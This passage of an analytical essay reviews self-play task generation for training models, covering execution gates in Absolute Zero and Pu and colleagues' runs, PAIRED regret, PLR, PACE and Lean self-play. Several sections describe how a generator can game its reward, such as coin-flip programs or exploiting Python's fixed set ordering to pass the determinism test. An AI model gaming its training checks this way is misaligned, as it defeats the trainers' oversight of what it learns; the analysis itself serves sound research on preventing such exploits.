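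The certificate is the computed output for deduction tasks, the generator's own input for abduction tasks, and the existing program for induction tasks. The abduction certificate has the same weakness as the earlier factoring example, because a generator could scramble a password with a hash function and ask for the password back. Zhao and colleagues give safety as the reason for their forbidden list, but the list also makes these hopeless tasks harder to write because it includes Python's main hashing modules.

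Two of the paper's experiments fit the view that rewarding the generator matters less than admitting only tasks whose answers have been computed. When the generator was prompted but not trained, the average score on coding and mathematics tests fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Extra rewards for complex or varied programs made no significant difference. But all these runs kept the admission rule, so they can't show what happens without it.

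### What a second run catches

The repeat run in step 3 is there to catch programs with random output. Suppose a program has $k$ equally likely outputs and the gate runs it $n$ times. All $n$ runs return one particular value with probability $(1/k)^n$, and there are $k$ values on which they could agree, so the program passes with probability

$$k \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n} = \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1}.$$

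| Equally likely outputs | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Zhao and colleagues use two runs, to save computation, so half of all coin-flip programs would get through. This sounds like a poor filter, but it does better once rejection has a price. In *Absolute Zero*, a proposal that fails validation earns −1. An admitted coin-flip program earns about 0.50 on average under the $1-s$ rule with zeros at the extremes, if the solver guesses evenly between the two outputs. The generator's average payment for submitting one is therefore

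$$0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times (-1) \approx -0.25.$$

A program with four outputs now averages a reward of about −0.59, though it was close to the best possible exploit in the earlier calculation. Both rewards are lower than that of any valid task, since even a trivial one earns zero.

Programs that are only slightly random pass more often, but they do less harm. If a program returns its usual value 99% of the time, two runs agree about 98% of the time, and the value they agree on is almost always the usual one.

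The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but in the code that Zhao and colleagues print, they aren't fully independent. The determinism test calls the function twice in one Python process. Python orders a set of strings using a random seed chosen when the process starts, so both calls use the same order and the test passes every time. A program that returns the first element of a set of four strings could therefore receive its full 0.65 with no risk of rejection. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether their generator ever exploited this gap. The forbidden list closes the more obvious gaps by excluding the modules for random numbers and clock time. Haluptzok and colleagues fixed Python's seed at zero, which makes the order repeatable but not much easier to predict by reading the code.

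### Seven training runs

Pu and colleagues tested the gate by training with and without it. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, as both generator and solver, and trained it on deduction tasks alone. The gate admitted a program only if it ran without an error and returned the same output twice. Without the gate, every proposal that the system could parse entered the pool.

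They also varied both rewards. The solver earned either 1 for matching the interpreter's output (the true-answer reward) or the share of its group of 16 attempts that gave the same answer (the agreement reward). The generator earned $1-s$, where $s$ was the share of eight attempts that matched the interpreter's output in one version and the output the generator had claimed for its own program in the other. The second version is very easy to exploit, because a generator that claims a wrong output makes every correct attempt count as a failure, which pushes its own reward towards the maximum.

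The table gives accuracy at predicting outputs in the coding task and in a simpler twin task. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in the coding task and 0.53 in the twin.

| Generator reward uses | Solver reward uses | Gate | Coding | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | True answers | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True answers | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed answers | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
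| True answers | True answers | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed answers | True answers | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True answers | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed answers | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

All three gated coding runs learned and all four ungated ones fell almost to zero. The same split appeared on separate tests of predicting inputs and writing code.

The third row is the best evidence for the gate. The generator could maximize its reward by making false claims, and the solver received no reward for correctness itself, yet accuracy still reached 0.67. That run used the interpreter's answers only to decide which programs to admit. The benefit apparently came from ensuring that each program had a definite answer, and grading with that answer added at most a few points.

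Some of the gain may have come simply from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form. Rewarding agreement can't easily teach a skill that most attempts lack, so a rise from 14% to 67% suggests that the model could already predict many of the outputs. Pu and colleagues don't separate improvement in presentation from improvement in prediction.

The twin task was meant to rule out peculiarities of Python. Its programs are expressions built from 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and each outputs exactly one whole number. Its gate requires an expression to evaluate without error on a grid of 25 small inputs, which mainly excludes expressions that divide by zero.

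Here the solvers with true answers stayed near their starting accuracy when the gate was off, while the solvers rewarded for agreement dropped well below it. The smaller differences in this column, such as 0.58 for the ungated run and 0.60 for the gated run, mean little because the test had only 150 items and each figure has a standard error of about 4 points.

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tried was sufficient without a gate, and they count the twin's deterministic language as a gate. That reading is fair, but it narrows the claim. Training on true answers seems to need tasks with definite answers, and a filter is one way to get them. A designer who can restrict the generator to a language without randomness may not need the filter for this purpose.

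### Two routes to collapse

The agreement reward fails because it rewards consensus whether or not the consensus is right. Suppose that ten of the 16 attempts answer 12 and six answer 14, and that 14 is correct. Each attempt that answers 12 receives 10/16, or 0.625, and each that answers 14 receives 0.375. The average is 0.531, so the wrong attempts have an advantage of +0.094 and the correct ones −0.156. The update makes 12 more likely, and the next group agrees on it more strongly. When all 16 attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so the update does not correct the error. In the ungated coding runs, Pu and colleagues found that the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means that the solver almost always agreed with itself and was almost never right.

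A gate doesn't remove this incentive, but it changes which answers attempts are likely to agree on. If a program has one correct output, attempts that trace the code properly all reach it, while mistakes tend to differ from one another. A program that crashes has no correct output, so attempts can agree on any habitual answer.

This may also explain the pattern on the twin task, where outputs are never ambiguous, so the gate can only have been removing expressions that fail to evaluate. Under the true-answer reward, such an expression presumably gives 16 failures and therefore no update, like the impossible tasks discussed earlier. The agreement reward instead reinforces whatever the attempts have in common, so impossible tasks train the solver to repeat itself as well as wasting computation.

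The coding runs with true answers collapsed differently. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on Python's random seed, on how it displays decimals, or on side effects, and the reward became uninformative. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but less clearly why accuracy fell from 0.14 to below 0.01. Updates from random rewards should mostly cancel out, causing a slow drift rather than near-total failure. The pool also included programs that crash, and the solver may have learned a kind of answer that suited them, but the published results don't show whether it did.

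### A generator with true answers sped up the collapse

In Pu and colleagues' coding experiments, giving the generator a more truthful reward did not remove the need for a gate. They compared the two ungated runs in which the solver was rewarded for agreement. The run whose generator used true answers collapsed in fewer steps than the run whose generator used claimed ones, a result they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that true answers lead the generator to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver can most easily settle into agreement. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

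The practical lesson seems sound, since a truthful generator reward didn't rescue an ungated run. The paradox has weaker support because it rests on one run of each kind, and the final accuracies on the twin task go the other way, with 0.38 for the generator that used true answers and 0.18 for the one that used claims. The explanation also seems to conflict with the same paper's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. If that claim is right, a generator that concentrates on clean programs should slow the collapse.

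### Letting a fraction of bad tasks through

Real gates make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues tested how many a training run can tolerate. They admitted each program that failed the check with probability $\varepsilon$, the leak rate, and trained with seven values of $\varepsilon$. Both rewards were the versions without true answers.

In-domain accuracy, meaning accuracy on the output prediction task the model was training on, fell only slightly from 0.674 with no leak to 0.668 at 5% and 0.651 at 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%.

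The problem was visible in training measurements at much lower leak rates than in the broader test average. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. The test average, which included easier and unrelated items, was 0.329 even at 40% leakage, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although the model had almost entirely lost the skill it was practising.

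The threshold between 20% and 40% doesn't say what share of bad tasks is tolerable, because the leak rate applies only to programs that fail. If a share $v$ of proposals is valid, the bad share of those admitted is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-v)}{v + \varepsilon(1-v)}.$$

At a leak rate of 20%, bad tasks make up about 2% of those admitted when nine proposals in ten are valid, and 64% when only one in ten is. The share can also change during a run. Pu and colleagues argue that admitted bad tasks shift what the generator produces, which would lead to more bad proposals and more leakage. They use this feedback to explain why self-play broke down sooner than a theory of noisy rewards on fixed tasks would predict. The comparison is loose, because that theory concerns errors in grading answers, while a leaky gate makes errors about which tasks to admit.

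Another run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak. Its accuracy was 0.420 at step 450 and 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.674 and 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence against relaxing the gate even once training is stable. But the run that leaked 5% from the beginning finished at 0.668, and it's hard to see why a later leak should do more damage. The simplest explanation is that runs with the same settings can differ by about 20 points, and the paper reports no repeats to rule this out. Variation of that size could explain the difference between 0.67 and 0.71 in the main table, but not the difference between 0.67 and 0.004.

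### When the supply of new tasks dries up

The strict gate kept training stable, but the solver eventually stopped improving. In the gated run with true answers throughout, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks were arriving. It then improved slowly until about step 440 by practising on tasks already in the pool, then stagnated. Late in the strict run of the leak experiment, only about 0.7% of the generator's proposals were eligible for the pool, or roughly one new task per step, given 8 prompts per step and 16 proposals for each.

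The gate does not seem to have limited the share of eligible tasks. If most of the rejected proposals had been failing programs, letting a fifth of them through should have raised that share considerably, but it stayed flat up to a leak rate of 20%. It rose only in the runs where the solver had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the limit was a "difficulty-matching window", and that the generator could no longer produce tasks in the right difficulty range for the solver. They recommend occasionally adding outside tasks instead of loosening the gate.

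The formula for the gate includes no difficulty window. If the gated runs used one anyway, they had a second filter, and the execution check alone may not explain their stability.

### How far the seven runs reach

The coding result is unlikely to be luck. If the gate made no difference and three of the seven runs were going to survive anyway, the chance of those being exactly the three gated ones would be 1 in 35. The leak experiment also suggests that the gate made a difference. But all the runs used one small model, so they don't show whether the result holds for larger ones. They also lasted at most 700 steps, which may be too short to reveal slower failures, like the drift towards useless theorems that Bailey and colleagues observed in long runs.

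An execution check can't show whether a task is worth doing. Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by requiring the generator to build new programs out of earlier ones. The new program often just returned the earlier program's result unchanged, which made the task valid and deterministic but no harder. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, a model generated bugs and learned to fix them, with unit tests as the only check. The tests established that a repair was correct but not that the bug was realistic. The generated bugs drifted away from the ones programmers encounter, and the model got worse at repairing real bugs even as it improved on its own.

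The claim about rewards also rests on a narrow set of them. Pu and colleagues tried two solver rewards but only one formula for the generator, $1-s$, and neither the formula nor their list of training settings makes an exception for $s = 0$. As stated, it pays the full 1 for a task that the solver never passes, where *Absolute Zero* pays nothing. With the gate on, this is tolerable for the same reason that it was tolerable to reward Alice for Bob's failures, since each admitted program has an answer. With the gate off, a program that crashes appears to earn the maximum. The ungated runs therefore seem to have paired an open gate with a reward for some of the very tasks that a gate would stop. (The difficulty window may mean that the code behaves differently from the formula.)

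Even if the reward had been zero at $s = 0$, programs with random output would still have earned the generator a high reward, so the ungated coding runs might have collapsed anyway. A fairer comparison would be between the gate and a generator reward that penalizes programs that crash or give two different outputs. That penalty would use the same information as the gate, but none of the seven runs included it.

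## The case for rewarding solvability instead of requiring proof

A designer can also admit tasks without proof and reward the generator for making them solvable. Dennis and colleagues did this in 2020 by adding a second solving agent, the antagonist. The generator gets the most reward when the antagonist does well on a task and the solver does badly. Impossible tasks can still enter training, but the generator gains nothing by producing them. This method requires no reference solution or validity check, and the generator never has to do its own tasks. Dennis and colleagues also present it as more general than the game between Alice and Bob, because Alice can only choose goals within an existing environment, while their generator builds new environments.

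### Paying for the gap between two agents

They called the method PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. (The protagonist is the solver.) Each round goes like this:

1. The generator builds a task $\theta$, such as a maze.
2. The antagonist and the solver each make several attempts at it, separately.
3. A program estimates the solver's regret from the two sets of returns.
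4. The generator updates to raise the regret, and both agents update to do better.

Regret is a term from decision theory for the difference between the best payoff available and the payoff actually obtained. For a solver with policy $\pi$ on task $\theta$, it is

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi),$$

where $U_\theta$ is the return on the task and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for it. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so PAIRED uses the antagonist as a stand-in. The estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the solver's mean return over $M$ attempts:

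$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}_\theta = \max_i U_\theta(\tau^A_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} U_\theta(\tau^P_j).$$

In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal in $m$ steps out of a possible $T$ gets a reward of $1 - 0.9\,m/T$, and an agent that never reaches it gets 0. For $T = 250$, the generator's reward is as follows.

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Solver's mean return | Generator earns |
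|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25-step route, both always succeed | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 25-step route, solver succeeds half the time | 0.91 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 25-step route, solver always fails | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 200-step route, solver always fails | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 200-step route, both always fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax gives the generator the maximum reward for an impossible maze. If the generator is instead rewarded for regret, measured as the gap between two agents' scores, it gets no more for an impossible maze than for one that both agents find trivial.

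Of the mazes that the solver always fails, the short one gives the generator more than three times as much reward as the long one. Dennis and colleagues argue that regret therefore rewards the generator most for the easiest task that the solver can't do, much as Alice's time-based reward did. As the solver masters the easy mazes, the generator has to build harder ones to keep getting rewarded. The higher reward for easier mazes depends on the bonus for speed. If the solver always got 1 for reaching the goal, the generator would get 1 for either maze and would have no incentive to start with the easier one.

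### What the equilibrium theorem requires

PAIRED comes with a theorem about where training would end up if it settled. Its setting is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing policy alone. The theorem adds a second condition, that the generator and the antagonist are jointly playing a best response, meaning that no combination of a task and an antagonist policy would produce more regret against the current solver. If both conditions hold, the solver's policy minimizes its worst-case regret:

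$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta,\,\pi^A}\; \big[\,U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi)\,\big].$$

The proof treats the generator and the antagonist as one player whose gain is exactly the solver's loss. This makes the game a two-player zero-sum game, so the standard minimax theorem applies. A related result shows that a policy with the smallest worst-case regret succeeds on every task where success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that success always earns a clearly higher reward than failure.

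The joint condition rules out an equilibrium in which the solver learns nothing. Suppose the generator always builds the same impossible maze, and both agents stand still in every maze. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the antagonist can't gain by moving in an impossible maze, and the generator can't gain by building a solvable one while the antagonist stands still. But the two could gain by changing together, with the generator opening a route and the antagonist walking it, so the joint condition isn't met.

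Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the solver does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is true in the example because both score zero. They also note that multi-agent learning may never converge. The theorem shows that the incentive is right in principle, but it doesn't guarantee anything about an actual training run, whereas Alice's demonstration rules out impossible goals from the first episode.

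### Mazes and a hopping robot

In the main experiments, the generator placed a starting point, a goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid, and the agents saw only a small area around themselves. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a minimax generator, which was the same system without the antagonist, and with random placement. They then tested the trained solvers on human-designed mazes, with 10 trials for each of five training runs. The two hardest mazes were Labyrinth and Maze.

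| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

On easier layouts, the methods performed more similarly. The exact percentages are uncertain because each method had only five training runs, and ten trials of one trained solver aren't ten independent results. The pattern still fits the explanation. During training, PAIRED's solver completed mazes with steadily longer routes, while the minimax solver progressed about as little as the one trained on random mazes.

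In a second experiment, the generator applied extra twisting forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Over 300 rounds of training, the generator's strength rose from a tenth of the robot's own to equal strength. At full strength, the minimax generator drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator was equally strong but left the task feasible, and the resulting policy performed better when mass and friction changed.

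These results strongly support PAIRED over minimax, but they are little help in comparing PAIRED with a gate, because the paper doesn't test a gated minimax generator. That test would have taken little extra computation in mazes, since the researchers already computed the shortest route in every generated maze and recorded a zero where there was none. They could have used the same calculation to reject impossible mazes. A gated minimax generator would presumably still build the hardest mazes it could, so PAIRED might well do better. But the experiments can't show how much of PAIRED's advantage came from avoiding impossible mazes and how much from keeping the difficulty near the solver's level.

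### When the antagonist can't do the task either

The reward is zero in both the first and last rows of the earlier table, so the generator gets the same signal from a maze that the antagonist can't yet solve as from a maze with no route. A reference solution would show which maze can be solved.

Rewarding regret is sometimes better than requiring proof that a solution exists, because a task earns a reward under PAIRED only if the antagonist, an agent that started out no more capable than the solver, can find a solution. The earlier factoring task passes a proof gate but would earn nothing under PAIRED, because the antagonist couldn't find the factors. The drawback is that a valuable task also earns nothing if it is too hard for both agents.

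The ambiguity matters most at the start of training, when neither agent can do much. Dennis and colleagues tried a second generator that went through the grid square by square, deciding what to put in each. With this generator, the solver completed mazes with routes of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. They suspect that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, so every maze earns zero and nothing pushes the generator towards better ones. They advise designers to make sure that even random choices by the generator often produce feasible tasks.

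An antagonist can also stop improving. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) trained agents to fill in forms and book flights on websites that a generator assembled from 40 building blocks, such as text boxes and menus. They point out that if the antagonist gets stuck, the generator can't push the solver any further once the solver catches up. PAIRED failed to learn at all in their experiments, partly, they say, because the two agents scored so similarly early in training that the regret was tiny. On a home page with dozens of links and one correct button, for instance, both agents mostly collect small penalties, and the difference between their scores means very little.

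Their first repair drops the fixed roles. With agents A and P, the generator earns

$$\max(R^A, R^P) - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P),$$

which is half the absolute difference between the two returns, so whichever agent did better serves as the antagonist. The second repair, a budget, pushes the generator to use fewer building blocks when the better agent is scoring badly and more when it is scoring well. With both repairs, agents completed more than 80% of the test tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels. The budget helped the original PAIRED too.

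It also changes the method by requiring the designers to know what makes a task harder. On websites, the number of elements is a reasonable guess, but other environments may have no similar quantity to adjust.

The flexible antagonist has a mixed record. Dennis and colleagues had tried it in mazes, where it did worse than a fixed antagonist. They attributed this to a loss of the coordination between generator and antagonist that their theorem requires. That explanation is plausible, but it seems to imply that a flexible antagonist would also do worse on websites, where Gur and colleagues found a considerable improvement.

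### A solver that falls behind

Even a capable antagonist doesn't guarantee that the solver learns. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, trained PAIRED on a car-racing game in which the generator draws the track. The solver fell behind early and never recovered. The generator could earn regret from tracks the antagonist happened to handle well, without making them harder, and after about two million steps the tracks became much simpler. After five million steps, the solver still couldn't drive simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, although both had trained on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm.

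Solvability wasn't the problem here. The antagonist was driving the tracks, so there was a demonstration for each one it completed. PAIRED, however, uses the antagonist's success only to compute a number for the generator, and the solver never sees how the antagonist did it. Mediratta and colleagues therefore borrowed an idea from OpenAI's robot arm and trained the solver to imitate the antagonist. They added a term to the solver's loss,

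$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^A \,\|\, \pi^P)\big],$$

where the second part measures how far the solver's choice of actions differs from the antagonist's in the situations that the solver meets. This is looser than copying Alice, whose recorded trajectory had definitely reached the goal. As written, the term pulls the solver towards the antagonist whether or not the antagonist succeeded.

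They also dealt with a fault in the generator, which tended to settle on a narrow range of designs. Their remedy was an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied, which they gave to the generator and both agents. In mazes with at most 25 blocks, the average solve rates on 12 test mazes were:

| Version | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| With imitation | 0.18 |
| With the entropy bonus | 0.45 |
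| With both | 0.59 |

Imitation alone did not help in these mazes, whereas Bob failed every robot-arm test without it. A demonstration can only teach what the generated tasks contain, so there is little to copy when the generator keeps producing near-empty mazes. In car racing, the best version combined the entropy bonus with imitation in which the solver and antagonist copied each other. In another set of mazes, with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus alone did best. The repairs work, but the best choice among them seems to vary by environment.

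### One lucky run

The estimate of regret has a bias in it. PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the solver's average, and a best attempt beats an average even when the two agents are equally good. Suppose that each attempt by either agent succeeds with probability $p$ and pays 1. The antagonist succeeds at least once in $M$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^M$, and the solver's mean return is $p$ on average, so the expected estimate is

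$$1 - (1-p)^M - p = (1-p) - (1-p)^M.$$

If each agent gets eight attempts, a generator that asks both to guess one of four random values would receive about 0.65 per task, the same average reward that the random program received earlier under the $1-s$ rule. Yet the true regret is zero, because no policy can do better than one correct guess in four.

Dennis and colleagues chose the maximum because they found it made the reward less noisy and better at picking out difficult but solvable mazes. One success proves that a route exists in their mazes because the outcome of each move is fixed, but in tasks where chance decides the outcome, it proves only that an agent can succeed by luck.

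*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of T-shaped mazes to show that exact regret can go wrong too. The goal is at the left end of the crossbar in one maze and at the right end in the other, and the solver can't see which maze it is in. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end.

Each maze is easy on its own, because a policy that always turns left scores 1 in the left-hand maze. But no single policy scores 1 in both. The solver's best policy against a hostile generator is to turn left half the time, which averages 0, so its regret is 1 in each maze and can't go any lower.

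Suppose the generator can also produce ordinary mazes, in which the solver can see everything it needs and gets a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. Regret in these mazes can never be more than 0.9, so a generator that maximizes regret will keep choosing the two T-mazes, each half the time. The solver has nothing left to learn from the T-mazes and may never see the ordinary ones, where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The solver has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, as the theorem guarantees, but may still be unable to solve an ordinary maze. The result about succeeding on every solvable task doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a single policy can solve them all.

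Requiring proof of solvability wouldn't exclude the two T-mazes, since each has a valid demonstration. But it would treat them like any other admitted task, whereas a regret objective rewards them more than any other task.

Beukman and colleagues propose to fix this by playing the regret game repeatedly. Once the solver has done as well as it can on the highest-regret tasks, the method fixes the solver's behaviour in every situation that could arise in them, removes those tasks from the generator's options, and starts a new game on the rest. They prove that each round keeps the original guarantee and never raises the worst regret among the remaining tasks. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, did much better than ordinary regret-based training in environments with a lot of irreducible regret. However, it trains a new generator and a new policy in each round, and has to track which situations belong to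 which earlier round. They describe it as a proof of concept and say that running it until it has covered every task would be infeasible in practice.

### Doing without the antagonist

Training an antagonist takes a lot of compute, and several later methods dropped it. The most influential is Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Jiang, Dennis and colleagues analysed and improved in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). PLR has no trained generator either. It draws random levels (particular mazes or tracks), scores each by how much the solver might still learn from it, keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer, and trains the solver on them again.

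The scores come from the solver's own forecasts. Alongside its policy, the solver trains a value function $V$, which predicts the return it will get from its current position. The error at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward, $o_t$ is what the solver observes, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The error is positive when things turn out better than the solver had predicted. Jiang and colleagues propose two scores for an attempt of $T$ steps. Positive value loss averages the favourable surprises:

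$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much later errors count. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the forecasts with the best return that the solver has ever had on the level:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big).$$

Neither formula tests whether a level can be solved. Suppose the solver turns into a corridor of a kind that usually leads to the goal, and its forecast rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a positive error of about 0.4. If the corridor turns out much later to be a dead end, $\lambda$ shrinks the resulting negative error almost to zero, so an impossible maze can have a positive score. MaxMC avoids this mistake because $R_{\max}$ stays at zero in a maze that the solver has never completed. But it has the same ambiguity as PAIRED, with the solver in the antagonist's place. Jiang and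 colleagues acknowledge that levels differ in the best return they allow, so nobody can know a level's true regret without an oracle. They also prove a guarantee about worst-case regret for robust PLR, a version of PLR that trains only on replayed levels. The guarantee holds at equilibrium and assumes that the method selects levels by true regret, but they don't prove that training reaches equilibrium.

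PLR nevertheless worked better than PAIRED. In mazes, PLR did better with well under 250 million training steps than PAIRED did with 3 billion. In car racing, robust PLR produced solvers that drove well on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, while PAIRED's generator drew ever simpler tracks. Adding replay to PAIRED's generator helped a great deal, but the combination still did worse than training on plain random tracks. The repairs of 2023 narrowed the gap. The repaired PAIRED scored 0.59 in the 25-block mazes, compared with 0.64 for robust PLR, and it came out ahead in car racing. PLR, which has no proof of solvability and no second agent to supply one, therefore clearly beat the original PAIRED, which needed several repairs to become competitive.

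### What the estimates measure

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that PLR's scores aren't good estimates of regret, despite PLR's success. They took a solver that PLR had trained to steer a simulated robot around obstacles and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. They then compared each level's scores with the solver's success rate $p$ on that level.

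Scores that identify levels the solver can still learn from should be highest where learnability, $p(1-p)$, is high. MaxMC scores did not correlate with $p(1-p)$ and correlated slightly with the success rate, $p$. Positive value loss did a little better, but its scores varied so much that it often ranked levels the solver had already mastered alongside the useful ones. As a result, the solver did much of its training on levels it could already solve.

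Rutherford and colleagues blame poor forecasts, since a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't judge its prospects well. The MaxMC formula may also contribute. If a level gives reward only at the goal, $R_{\max}$ is zero until the solver first succeeds, and then jumps close to its maximum. When the forecasts are unreliable, that jump is the most informative part of the score, and it mainly reflects whether the solver has succeeded before.

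They don't reject regret as a target, because it performed well in the settings where they could compute it exactly. For other settings, they propose a simpler rule called Sampling for Learnability. By default, it tries the solver on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest $p(1-p)$, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels for 50 rounds before sampling again. The rule outperformed PLR and related methods in all four environments they tested. It also brings back a kind of certificate, since a level scores above zero only if the solver has completed it at least once.

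Their evaluation also needed a solvability check. To measure robustness, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels and looked at how each solver did on its own worst few per cent. If they had included unsolvable levels, the worst few per cent would have been mostly those, since every solver scores zero on them.

### PACE

*PACE* (2026) does not estimate regret or success. Yuan, Yin and colleagues object that regret measures what a solver could in theory gain from a level, not what it gains at its current stage, so selecting by regret often picks levels beyond the solver's capacity. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that regret favours the easiest unsolved task, though both can be true, depending on the rewards. A speed bonus makes easy levels yield more reward, but a level that the best policy can solve and the solver is far from solving still has high regret.

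PACE measures how much a level changes the solver. It lets the solver attempt the level, computes the update that would follow, and scores the level by the size of that update:

$$S = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, not for a task, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The justification takes two lines. A small change in the parameters improves the objective $J$ by roughly the gradient times the change. If the change is itself a step along the gradient, $\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} = \alpha \nabla J$, then the improvement is

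$$\Delta J \approx \nabla J^{\top}(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} \rVert^2.$$

High-scoring levels go into a replay buffer, as in PLR. The method needs neither an antagonist nor proof that a level can be solved. An impossible maze gives no reward, so most of the update it causes must come from errors in the solver's predictions, and the maze should usually score low.

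On 12 mazes designed by people, PACE averaged 96.4% over the middle half of its results, compared with 80.8% for PLR, the strongest alternative tested. The training mazes were random, with around 74 obstacles in a grid 15 squares wide, so many of them presumably had no route to the goal. The result is therefore fairly direct evidence that a solver can learn well from unchecked levels, as long as something steers training towards the useful ones. In Craftax, a much more complex survival game, PACE scored 0.694 and robust PLR 0.618, but the confidence intervals (0.532 to 0.850 and 0.361 to 0.832) overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

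Yuan and colleagues describe their derivation as idealized, and one of its assumptions matters for ill-posed tasks. The solver never has the true gradient, only an estimate $\hat g$ from a few attempts. If the estimate is right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g \rVert^2 = \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 + \text{the variance of } \hat g,$$

and the score counts the variance as progress. A task with a random outcome could therefore keep scoring well while teaching nothing. The T-mazes would probably get through as well. Practice in the left-hand maze really does improve the solver's performance there, and the next visit to the right-hand maze undoes it, so both keep producing large updates.

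The experiments don't test either case. They also leave out PAIRED, whose extra agents make the computation hard to compare. Sampling for Learnability is missing too, so the experiments don't show whether the size of an update is a better guide than how often the solver succeeds.

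## The case that solvable tasks can still be useless

A generator that gets no reward for impossible tasks can still produce degenerate ones, which are solvable but teach the solver little. On this view, training needs both a certificate and a test of whether the task is relevant or well made.

Wei and colleagues, who gave the example of endless long multiplication, point out that the solver eventually stops learning while the generator keeps getting the maximum reward. They conclude that designers shouldn't run self-play long enough for the generator to exploit the rules fully. Bailey and colleagues want to run it for as long as possible, so they need another way to keep the generator useful.

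### Why Lean suits the question

They work in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. A Lean proof is close to a perfect certificate. The theorem is both the instruction and the thing the checker tests, as in the puzzles of Haluptzok and colleagues. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a lucky guess can't make an unprovable theorem look provable. (Theorems with contradictory assumptions do get through, because anything follows from a contradiction.)

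In Self-Guided Self-Play, the solver certifies that a theorem is solvable by proving it. The generator gets no reward for a theorem that the solver never proves, and the solver learns from accepted proofs. So if the generated theorems don't help, the reason can't be that they were impossible.

### A generator, a solver and a judge

All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that its developers trained to write Lean proofs. The judge, which Bailey and colleagues call the Guide, stays frozen while the other two train separately. Their aim is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, which range from school to undergraduate mathematics. Each round goes like this:

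1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the generator writes one related but simpler theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each generated theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The judge compares each generated theorem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on accepted proofs of the theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts, and the generator trains on its reward.

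The generator's reward is a product,

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

The first factor is $1 - s$, except that it is zero when the solver never succeeds or when the solve rate $s$ is among the top 30% in the batch. The second combines three marks from the judge:

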